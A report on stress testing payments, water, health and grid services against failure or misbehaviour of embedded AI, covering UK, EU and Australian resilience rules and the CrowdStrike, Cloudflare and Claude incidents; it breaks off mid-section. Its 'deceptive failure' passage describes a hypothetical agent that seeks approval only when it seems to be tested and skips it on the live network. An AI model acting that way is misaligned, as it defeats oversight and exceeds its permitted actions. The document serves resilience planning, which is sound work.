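# Stress testing critical services against the failure or misbehavior of embedded AI

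## Impact tolerances and the ways an embedded AI component can fail

Stress testing a critical service means simulating a disruption to find out whether the service can keep running, or recover before the people who rely on it are seriously harmed. Operators of payments, power, water, transport, health care and communications run such tests for floods, cyberattacks and failed data centers. Many of them now also rely on embedded AI, meaning an AI model or agent whose output a service depends on. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. The operator may have built the embedded AI, bought it inside another product, or be calling it from an outside provider. Like any software, it can stop working. It can also keep running but produce wrong output, go wrong at the same time as its backup, or behave differently when conditions change or when someone is testing it.

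An operator preparing for embedded AI to fail or misbehave has to decide what to limit, what to test, and what a passed test can prove. Much of the vocabulary for these decisions comes from the UK's financial regulators. It applies to a water company or a hospital with little change, and one bank service is enough to introduce it.

### Payment screening as an example

Before a bank releases a customer's payment, it compares the names with sanctions lists and looks for signs of fraud. Suppose a bank has given this job to a machine-learning model, which scores each payment and either releases it or holds it for a human analyst.

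An important business service is a service to outside users whose disruption could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the wider system. Here the service is making payments, and screening is one step in it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, tells firms not to list purely internal functions as important services, but to include them in the chain of activities behind a service that cannot run without them. The PRA gives the example of a trade that needs clearance from the risk department. Payment screening is also an internal function, but if the screening model stops, payments either stop too or go out unchecked.

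The impact tolerance is the maximum disruption to that service that the bank will accept, usually stated as a length of time plus other measures. In a simple method the PRA describes, the bank judges the harm if payments were down for, say, an hour, then half a day, then a day, until it reaches a length at which the harm would be intolerable. It then sets the tolerance below that length. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, takes much the same approach. Its *Building operational resilience* sets the tolerance at the first point at which disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or risk to market integrity. The tolerance has to hold at peak times, such as payday. The bank can also add a measure of volume, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. Suppose this bank settles on four hours.

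A firm's impact tolerance can depend on whose harm it considers. In an example from the PRA, a firm that holds securities for asset managers judges that a disruption would harm its clients after six hours, because they could not settle their trades, and put its own soundness at risk after eight. If the firm prepares to meet the six-hour limit, it will also meet the eight-hour one.

To test whether it can stay within its four-hour tolerance, the bank needs a severe but plausible scenario, meaning a disruption harsh enough to threaten the tolerance and credible enough to plan for. For example, the company that hosts the model might have an outage at noon on payday, when a third of the analysts are off sick. The PRA suggests making scenarios harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer. It also wants firms to run some tests in which they expect to exceed the tolerance, so that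 managers know the conditions under which they cannot stay within it. A reverse stress test starts with a failure of the service, such as a day without payments or a thousand payments sent to sanctioned people, and works back to the events that could cause it.

To get through the afternoon, the bank needs a fallback, a staffed or automated way to deliver the service without the AI component. It might or might not have kept the rules engine that the model replaced, with analysts to handle whatever the rules cannot decide. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, discusses a firm that replaces its rules engine with a machine-learning model and then decommissions the engine. Shelby calls the resulting dependency "irreducible", because losing the model means losing the service. A "degradable" dependency leaves a slower manual or rule-based path that works within the tolerance, and a "substitutable"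 one leaves another model or provider to switch to. A firm's register of systems may well list a human fallback even though the people who could do the work have left or forgotten how. Shelby's cases are stylized examples from finance, so they show how a listed fallback can turn out not to exist, but not how often this happens.

### Recovery objectives, risk appetite and capital tests

An impact tolerance applies to a whole service, while a recovery time objective is a target for restoring one system. The bank might give its model servers an objective of two hours. If they fail and come back on schedule, but analysts then need three more hours to clear the payments that piled up, the service breaches its tolerance even though the servers met their objective. The service can also stay within tolerance when the servers miss their objective. They might stay down for a week, but customers would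 notice very little if the rules engine took over within the hour. The PRA therefore treats recovery objectives as requirements on the resources beneath a service, which the firm sets so that the service stays within tolerance.

Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organization is willing to take in pursuit of its aims, and it accounts for likelihood. A board may reasonably accept a bad outage that it expects once in fifty years but not one that it expects every year. For impact tolerances, by contrast, the PRA tells firms to assume that the disruption has happened and to ignore its cause and probability when they set the limit. If a customer's house purchase falls through because a payment did not arrive, the harm to the customer is the same however unlikely the failure was.

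This is convenient for anyone dealing with AI, since nobody has a long record from which to estimate how often a given model will fail. But likelihood still matters when the bank chooses its scenarios, because they have to be "plausible". The PRA discourages firms from spending much time on relative probabilities and points them to past incidents and near misses as a source of scenarios. These provide little material for kinds of failure that have few precedents.

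Capital stress tests measure losses. A regulator writes a scenario, typically a deep recession. Each bank works out what it would lose on its loans and investments, and the regulator compares the capital that remains with a minimum. For example, a bank that starts with capital worth 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more) and loses 5 percentage points ends at 7 percent, so it passes if the minimum is 6 percent.

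An operational stress test measures time and harm to users, and its remedies are much less interchangeable than capital. A pound of capital absorbs a pound of loss whether the loss came from mortgages or oil. Spare analysts are no use when the payment network is down, and a bank with plenty of capital may still be unable to send a payment. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, pointed out that when a bank fails financially, deposit insurance gives customers access to their money, and debt whose holders can be made to absorb losses lets the largest firms keep operating. For a cyber disruption, Breeden could only ask what the equivalent should be. It might be a system that lets one bank take over another's basic functions, completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from bare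 machines.

Either kind of exercise can be a supervisory stress test, which a regulator runs or requires to see whether firms withstand a common scenario. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, Breeden explained that the Bank of England is analyzing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, which will inform its broader stress testing. The Bank is also working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests. A good result in the broader stress testing would be almost no evidence of whether the bank in our example could screen payments without its model.

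### Five failures and four assumptions

In an ordinary operational test, the operator picks a scenario, removes a resource and checks whether the service recovers within its impact tolerance. To conclude from a pass that the service would also survive a real disruption, the operator has to assume that failure is visible, that backups are independent, that the scenario stays fixed once chosen, and that behavior under test predicts behavior in service. These assumptions are fairly safe for a flooded data center, where everyone can see the water and it does not react to the operator's response. Embedded AI can fail in five ways, and four of them each undermine one of the assumptions.

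**Outage or withdrawal.** The component stops, or its provider takes it away. For example, a hospital's emergency department might use an outside company's model to rank arriving patients by urgency, and lose the connection to it. This breaks none of the four assumptions. Staff know at once, and the hospital can rehearse ranking patients by hand. Breeden cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 as a case in which a patch itself disrupted operations, and AI components are open to that sort of accident too. Withdrawal is harder to handle than an outage because, if the provider has retired the model for good, there is nothing to restore and a recovery time objective means little. The hospital must choose and check a replacement, and may have to rely for weeks on a fallback that it rehearsed for an afternoon.

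**Silent degradation** occurs when output keeps arriving on time but becomes less correct. A water company uses a model to set the dose of a treatment chemical. After a drought, the river water differs from anything in the model's training data. The model still sets a dose every five minutes, but each is a little further from the correct one. The assumption that failure is visible no longer holds. Shelby points out that monitoring will show a healthy service throughout if it checks only whether the system responds.

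A similar failure occurred in payments, in an automated system that nobody described as AI. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling Bank, a configuration error caused the bank to check individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people and organizations on the UK sanctions list from July 2017 to January 2023. For the last seven months of that period, the system produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers. Starling kept no figures on alert volumes, which might have revealed the problem. After fixing the error, it rescreened its 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts to review. At least one sanctioned person had opened an account. The system did not degrade, since it was wrong from the start, but a tolerance measured in hours of downtime would not have detected the error in those five and a half years.

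Shelby concludes that tolerances need to cover correctness as well as availability, and that firms should decide in advance how wrong a model may be before they treat it as failed. Existing guidance already supports the principle, since the PRA says that a service which keeps running with insufficient integrity is outside its tolerance. Firms still lack a way to measure integrity and to determine when the tolerance period begins. If our bank's model goes wrong on Tuesday and nobody notices until Friday, the four-hour tolerance will have expired long before the failure is discovered. It is also unclear what the bank should do on Friday, because stopping payments hurts customers and letting them run may be worse. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, the relevant chapter of its rulebook, says that resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the harm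 of staying closed until the repair is complete.

**Correlated failures** occur together more often than independent failures would. Suppose an airport passes each bag through two scanners from different vendors. If each scanner misses one dangerous item in 100, and the misses are independent, only one item in 10,000 will get past both. But if both vendors trained their models on the same archive of images, and both models miss the same oddly packed items, the pair could miss almost one in 100. The second scanner would then add very little as a backup.

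The same thing can happen across a whole sector. Shelby notes that if many firms use one provider's model, a fault in it reaches all of them at once, and no single firm can see the shared dependency. Customers who would have switched to a competitor find that it is affected too. In a speech, Breeden urged authorities to assign a higher likelihood to disruptions that hit several firms together. The categories overlap because a bad model update that reaches twenty banks is silent degradation inside each bank and correlated failure across them.

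**Adaptive failure** occurs when a component causes harm by changing its behavior in response to stress, incentives or other systems. Suppose a power grid operator tests for the sudden loss of a generating station and finds that it has enough reserve. When a station is actually lost, prices jump and AI agents managing thousands of home batteries all start selling. The price then collapses, and they all switch to charging. The test assumed that the scenario would stay fixed once chosen, so it left out the swings in supply and demand that the agents' reactions caused.

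This worry is most developed in finance. Breeden warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify market volatility. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to one another. For now the worry is mainly about the future. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank and its partners are running simulations to learn which features of an agent's design produce herding.

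In a **deceptive failure**, the component hides its misbehavior or misbehaves only when it does not appear to be under test. Suppose a telephone company tries out an agent that reconfigures its network. In the test environment, where customers have names like "Test User 14", the agent asks for approval before every risky change. On the live network, it skips this step when it is behind schedule. The term applies even if the agent intends nothing. Good behavior only has to correlate with signs of a test, which undermines the assumption that behavior under test predicts behavior in service. Breeden's speech raised the possibility of models becoming harder to evaluate and control, and cited evidence that some already behave differently in tests than in realistic use.

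Even then, the telephone company can learn something reliable by cutting the agent off and testing whether its engineers can run the network by hand within the tolerance. That result does not depend on how the agent behaves when it appears to be under observation. If the test instead leaves the agent running to see whether it keeps to its limits, a pass is good evidence only for conditions that the agent treats the same way as the test.

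## What the rules require of operators, and the dispute over AI-specific tests

A UK bank must set a limit on disruption to its payments and test whether it can stay within that limit. The EU laws that cover telephone companies, water suppliers and hospitals require them to manage risks and report incidents, but not to set such a limit. UK regulators and a parliamentary committee disagreed for much of 2026 about whether the UK's general duty is enough when AI fails.

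### The duties on UK financial firms

The UK rules, explained in the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/21 and the FCA's policy statement PS21/3, took effect on 31 March 2022. They require a firm to identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, map the resources behind them, run tests, and fix the weaknesses it finds. The bank in our example has taken the first two steps by identifying payments as its service and setting a tolerance of four hours. A transition period ended on 31 March 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026), so firms must now be able to stay within their tolerances.

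To map the service, the bank documents the people, processes, technology, facilities and information needed to deliver it. For screening, it would list the model, the company that hosts it, the supplier of the sanctions lists and the analysts who review held payments. AI embedded inside another product is easy to leave off the map. If the analysts' case-management software starts using an outside company's language model to summarize alerts, the bank has a new dependency without having bought anything. The map should also show whether the fallback relies on the same provider as the model it replaces.

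Under the PRA's guidance, the firm then writes a testing plan, which can combine paper exercises, simulations and tests on live systems. The tests concern response and recovery, so even if a report shows that the screening model is 99 percent accurate, the firm still needs to find out what happens when it fails. Firms that change their operations more often should test more often. By that standard, a bank whose provider updates the model every month should test more often than it did when it ran the same rules engine for ten years.

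The tests must not pose a material risk of disruption. Switching the model off for an hour on a quiet Sunday may be acceptable, but feeding wrong scores into live payments to see whether anyone notices would be much harder to justify. The bank would probably have to test silent degradation on a copy of the system, with analysts who may guess that it is an exercise.

For important outsourced work, the PRA expects contracts to require both sides to implement and test contingency plans. One scenario it suggests is a failure at a supplier or further down the supplier's supply chain. The bank can test its own plan by blocking its connection to the model, but it would not learn from this how fast the provider would repair a faulty update or how many other banks would be waiting for the same repair.

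After testing, the FCA expects firms to be on track to fix the vulnerabilities they have found, to hold lessons-learned exercises, and to have plans for communicating with staff and outsiders during a disruption. Each firm also keeps a written self-assessment, which the PRA wants to cover the assumptions behind the firm's scenarios and any known risk that the firm will fail to stay within a tolerance.

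Firms do not have to keep their services within tolerance in every scenario. The PRA accepts, for example, that some could not do so if power or telecommunications were unavailable. Boards judge whether a failure in a particular scenario is acceptable and must be able to explain their reasoning to supervisors. This leaves a lot of discretion over AI. The PRA's guidance calls for tests of integrity as well as availability but does not prescribe the scenario, so a bank could test for a corrupted ledger every year without ever considering a model that has started to miss sanctioned names.

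The FCA reviewed firms' self-assessments in March 2026. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA reflects on operational resilience regime one year on*, many firms had mature governance, and the FCA cited the 2025 disruptions at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare to show why resilience matters. Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties* reports that the FCA has since introduced duties to report operational incidents and, for some firms, to submit an annual register of material third parties. By comparing registers, the regulator might spot an AI provider that many banks share. It would miss a model that a supplier gets from another company and builds into its product, unless the registers also list suppliers' own suppliers.

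### What other rules make an operator measure

Two other financial regimes closely resemble the UK's. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Prudential Standard CPS 230, from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), took effect in July 2025 for banks, insurers and pension funds. Outside finance, the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers essential services such as energy, transport, water and health, while its NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in those sectors and others. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. These rules differ a good deal in what they require people to decide before anything goes wrong.

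| Rules | What someone must fix in advance | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | The maximum tolerable disruption to each important business service, as a length of time plus any other relevant measure | The firm |
| DORA | A recovery time and a recovery point for each function | The firm |
| CPS 230 | The maximum length of disruption, maximum data loss and minimum service level for each critical operation | The firm, with its board's approval |
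| Critical Entities Resilience Directive and NIS2 | No limit on disruption | Nobody |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's level of accuracy, and how to measure it | The system's provider |

CPS 230 requires an Australian bank to decide in advance what minimum level of service it will maintain under its alternative arrangements. A time limit alone can leave it unclear whether a service has resumed. Suppose the screening model fails, and after three hours analysts are clearing payments by hand at 15 percent of the normal rate. A bank with only a four-hour tolerance could argue that the service has resumed. An Australian bank that had set its minimum at 50 percent of normal volume would be outside its tolerance and would have to notify APRA within 24 hours.

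The bank could include correctness in that minimum, for example by capping the share of true sanctions matches that the manual process may miss. This would discourage analysts from clearing the queue by approving payments without checking them properly. It would help less with silent degradation, because the minimum applies while the bank is running on its alternative arrangements, and a bank that has not noticed its model going wrong will not have switched to them.

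DORA's measures come from the management of computer systems. Besides a recovery time, firms need a recovery point, which is the maximum period of recent data they can accept losing. If a server fails and the recovery point is one hour, the firm needs a usable copy of its data from within the last hour. But if a screening model has been wrong since Tuesday, a copy from the last hour doesn't help on Friday, because it contains three days of wrong decisions. The bank would need to go back to Tuesday and rescreen everything since.

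DORA does direct firms to analyze their impact tolerance for technology disruptions as part of their overall strategy, which brings it closer to the UK approach. It also requires yearly tests of the systems that support critical or important functions. Supervisors select some firms that must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. The testers imitate hostile outsiders, so the exercise is a poor test of what happens when a model fails without being attacked.

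The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gave governments until July 2026 to identify the operators it covers. Each operator must then assess its risks, take measures to prevent incidents and recover from them, and report significant disruptions within 24 hours. It judges significance by the number of users affected, the length of the disruption and the size of the area affected. A UK bank would use similar measures to set a tolerance in advance, whereas these operators apply them after a disruption. NIS2 similarly requires business continuity and crisis management, and an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A water company could comply with both directives without writing down how many hours of unsafe or interrupted supply it would regard as intolerable.

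The AI Act regulates the AI component itself. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Systems for triaging emergency patients, like the one in our hospital example, are in a separate high-risk category. Providers must declare how accurate their high-risk systems are and design them to withstand errors and faults. Organizations that use these systems must monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them.

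Declared accuracy measures correctness, which the resilience rules mostly do not, but it measures the correctness of the model rather than the service. The hospital cannot work out from a declared accuracy of 98 percent how long it can rank patients by hand. The critical infrastructure category is also narrow. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. It is doubtful that the water company's dosing model fits this description, because the treatment works cannot run without a dose. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these categories, to December 2027 at the latest.

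The most specific text for operators of physical plant is non-binding guidance. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries, including Australia and the UK, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for model accuracy to drift, and make sure the plant can keep running safely when the AI fails. They also warn that staff may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. An engineer could turn most of this advice into test scenarios, but the principles set no limits to test against.

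### The argument for AI-specific tests

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinizes the UK's finance ministry and financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services on 20 January 2026. According to a summary by the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the regulators told the committee that existing rules gave enough protection and that they dealt with AI problems as they occurred. The committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough. It cited the risks of cyberattacks, reliance on overseas AI and cloud companies, and trading systems that move together and could in the worst case cause a financial crisis. Neither the Bank of England nor the FCA was running AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, and the committee recommended that both do so.

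In the Bank's reply of 1 April, Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank argued that its rules should specify outcomes rather than technologies, because technology changes quickly. Its 2023 principles for managing model risk apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. Many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely. Their answers are evidence that firms can adopt AI under the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would catch AI failures, since firms have an interest in avoiding new rules.

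The two sides disagreed less about stress testing than their argument suggests. Breeden agreed that stress testing is a valuable tool for AI and described the Bank's work on scenarios. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had judged that financial firms' use of advanced AI did not yet pose a risk to the whole system, though it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". The FCA's reply, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarizes, relied mainly on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and on the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the regulators' shared position as no AI-specific rules, but more guidance on how existing rules apply.

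A better argument for general rules than those in the letter is that an impact tolerance applies whatever the cause of a disruption, so it already covers a failed model, whereas a separate regime would have to define "AI". A test for wrong output from any automated system could have caught Starling's misconfigured sanctions screening, which an AI-only test would have missed.

The committee's case is strongest where several firms are involved. A bank that writes its own scenarios can find that it would survive the loss of a model by sending work to another provider, without knowing that other banks have chosen the same provider. A supervisory stress test with a common scenario could expose this.

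But the committee's recommendation aimed to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", and such a test would probably estimate losses and price movements. An operational test needs its own scenario, and most of the AI work that regulators have published for operational tests concerns a different danger, attackers who use AI.

Breeden's letter mentions two severe but plausible scenarios from a joint taskforce of authorities and firms, and both involve attackers using new AI. In May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available. It urged firms to strengthen their cyber defenses, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. The concern was urgent because these models can find software weaknesses quickly, and attackers can study a new patch to learn which flaws remain in systems that have not installed it. In September,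 the FCA published a review of how firms were preparing, which set no new expectations, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The FCA's questions to firms included whether they consider important business services when deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A bank could follow all this advice and still not have tested what happens when its own screening model goes wrong without an attacker.

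### How the regulators' position moved

In a June speech, Breeden put the matter differently, saying that the regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human to approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden said more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed, and also raised the idea of market-wide kill switches for faulty trading models.

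This was a real concession but not a reversal, because the April letter had already promised to keep the technology-neutral approach under review, and Breeden's doubts in June arose from agents that trade or make purchases. But human approval also matters to operational tests. A bank may list "an analyst checks each decision" as the control that would catch a bad model. If an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and an analyst can check 60, the control covers 0.6 percent of them. The bank would need to test whether checking so few actions would reveal the failure in time.

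The FCA kept its existing rules and repeated in June that it did not intend to write new ones for AI. On 19 October it published the guidance it had promised, *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and the services in which it lets firms try out AI. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The committee had asked for guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' accountability, so operational resilience was an addition. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

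Latham & Watkins noted that firms had welcomed the absence of AI-specific rules but had struggled to work out how the existing ones apply in new and untested situations. Examples help firms do this and give supervisors something to compare a firm with. Latham & Watkins expected closer scrutiny and advised firms to check their uses of AI against the examples. But the examples do not make every firm run the same test, so they cannot address the committee's point about shared weaknesses.

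In November, the FCA followed with guidance on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms and their senior managers remain responsible whether they build a system or buy it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls those risks require in real time and under stress. The requirement on controls is close to a duty to stress test an agent. A regulator could reasonably ask a bank to show that it can stop its payment agent during a surge in fraud and that payments continue afterward. But the FCA expects the bank to understand and control the agent, and the bank must still decide for itself how much disruption or error to accept.

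Supervisors have also been pressing banks in private. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank wanted banks to improve their recovery plans because of rapid advances in AI. It also reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't easily assess private pressure, but it suggests that a bank may face demands well beyond the published rules. The cyber and operational resilience stress test that the Bank of England plans for 2027 is the obvious opportunity for a common test of embedded AI.

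### Critical third parties

A bank can prepare for the failure of its AI provider, but it usually has little power to make the provider more resilient. The UK's critical third parties regime gives regulators that power. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services those companies provide to financial firms. A designated company has to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service that the system depends on, and test itself against severe but plausible scenarios. Its customers keep their own duties, so a bank could not use its model provider's designation to justify having no fallback.

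The regulators published the final rules in November 2024. Breeden's letter confirmed that a provider of AI services could qualify for designation, but as of 1 April 2026 the Treasury had not designated anyone. The committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, and did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year.

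The EU moved sooner, with its financial supervisors naming 19 critical technology providers in November 2025 under a similar part of DORA. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many banks use AI models through those clouds, so supervisors gained some visibility into the infrastructure that runs the models. The list did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. If a model developer released a faulty update, banks using the model could get wrong answers even while the clouds ran normally.

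## What surveys and incidents show about AI in live services

The harm a faulty model update would do to banks depends on how much of their important work runs on outside models. The most direct evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Surveys count systems but provide little information about how they fail, so operators have to learn that from the accounts companies and public bodies give after something goes wrong.

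### Dependence on outside AI in UK finance

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the regulators received answers from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies. Only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those, 80 percent had deployed agents, and another 14 percent planned to do so within a year.

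Most firms gave their agents little freedom. Eighty percent used agents to support human decisions, 46 percent had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a firm can have several kinds of agents.

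Two percent of 105 is about two firms. Even if the 105 were a random sample of UK financial firms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7 percent. The other 91 respondents may also use agents differently, and the regulators presented the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

The most common agents help staff with office work or write code. DIGIT reports that 16 percent of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34 percent either did so or planned to. No more than 9 percent expected to use them within the coming year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Today, therefore, few of these firms could face an agent that sends thousands of wrong payments. But an agent can disrupt payments without permission to send them. A coding agent, for example, could introduce a configuration error like Starling's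 while updating the screening system.

Dependence on outside suppliers is already much more common than autonomy. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties supplied 39 percent of all AI systems in the survey, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, the share was 53 percent, up from 35 percent in 2024.

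Firms gave this high rating to 7 percent of their systems, down from 16 percent in 2024, yet the number of highly rated systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, and the number of highly rated third-party systems must have grown by at least half. Some of that growth may come from a change in who answered, since the regulators warned that the respondents and scope differed from earlier years. The ten firms with the most systems also accounted for 43 percent of the total, so a few large firms could change these figures substantially.

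The type of AI has changed too. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17 percent of use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In 2026, generative AI, a closely related category, made up 56 percent of systems. A bank can check a fraud score against what later happened to the payment, but it has more difficulty measuring how often a written summary of a fraud alert is wrong, because it must first decide what a correct summary would contain.

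Only 24 percent of the firms surveyed reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77 percent for AI they had built, and 81 percent relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Although 94 percent had a firmwide AI policy, only about half had ongoing monitoring. If our bank relied on its vendor's assurances and did no monitoring, it would not learn that its screening model had degraded until the vendor found out and told it.

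Suppliers are also concentrated. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A small trial counts as much in that figure as a system that screens every payment, so it is only a rough guide to how much would stop if one of the three failed. Firms expect the danger to grow, with 40 percent rating their dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern at present and 63 percent giving that rating for one to three years ahead.

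The Treasury has since designated its first critical third parties, the UK or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight reports that regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Like the EU's list, the UK's includes no company whose main business is developing AI models.

### The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a useful comparison because no AI model failed. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it released an update to the software's settings, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). SC Magazine UK reports that one part of the software checked 21 inputs, but the part that used them received only 20, so it tried to read data that was not there. Windows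 computers that loaded the update crashed. CrowdStrike had no test for the case that exposed the mismatch.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the crash affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but essential services depended on many of them. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals interrupted critical care and financial institutions could not serve clients, according to GAO's *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates* (2024).

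The failure was easy to notice, but recovery took much longer because a computer that cannot start cannot download a repair. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) describes a Microsoft tool that repaired machines from a USB drive, so someone had to be at the machine. Ten days after the update, about 99 percent of the Windows machines running the software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). An operator that had planned to repair its machines centrally within four hours would have needed to send staff to them instead.

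Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 had a similar cause, but the bad file belonged to a machine-learning system. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, and a model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model uses a list of traits, called features, stored in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network to react to new kinds of bots.

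Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that engineers had changed the access permissions on a database, and the query that builds the model's feature file began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software handling web traffic crashed instead of carrying on without bot scores, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages.

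The model's judgment did not cause the failure. An engineer who considered only a drop in the bot detector's accuracy would have missed that it could stop all traffic. For our bank, the equivalent question is whether payments stop, go out unchecked or go to analysts when the screening model returns an error instead of a score.

The same file also affected customers on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A monitoring system that checked only for error pages would not have detected this failure.

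An automated test detected the outage at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic. Engineers were not confident that the file was responsible until 13:37, and they had most traffic flowing again 53 minutes later. The cause was hard to identify because the database change was still spreading, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team suspected an attack. An exercise that opens by telling staff that the model's input file is corrupt skips the diagnosis, which took up most of the time before the main repair here.

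At 13:05 engineers switched two affected services to the older traffic software as a fallback. This reduced the harm, but the fallback was weaker than it looked because it was reading the same bad file. Many customers had trouble making their own changes because they could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts slowed the panel again until about 15:30, and Cloudflare did not report full recovery until 17:06.

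Suppose our bank's customers make payments through a website behind Cloudflare. If the site recovered with most of the traffic at 14:30, the interruption lasted about three hours, within the bank's four-hour tolerance. If the site depended on one of the services that recovered last, the interruption lasted more than five and a half hours, exceeding that tolerance. The bank could not have known at noon which would happen. Improvised workarounds also carry risks. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies to ask themselves, including who approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary ones had become permanent.

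CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both sent a data file quickly to many machines without checking that their software could handle it. The same test of a bad update would have been relevant to both, which supports the Bank of England's argument for rules that do not depend on the technology. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as carefully as it checks user input and to add more ways to switch features off across its network.

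### Degraded answers from Claude

In August 2025, three separate bugs made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. An outage test would not have found the bugs, because requests continued to get answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces them to the systems that run the models rather than to the models themselves.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 percent of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made these errors much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

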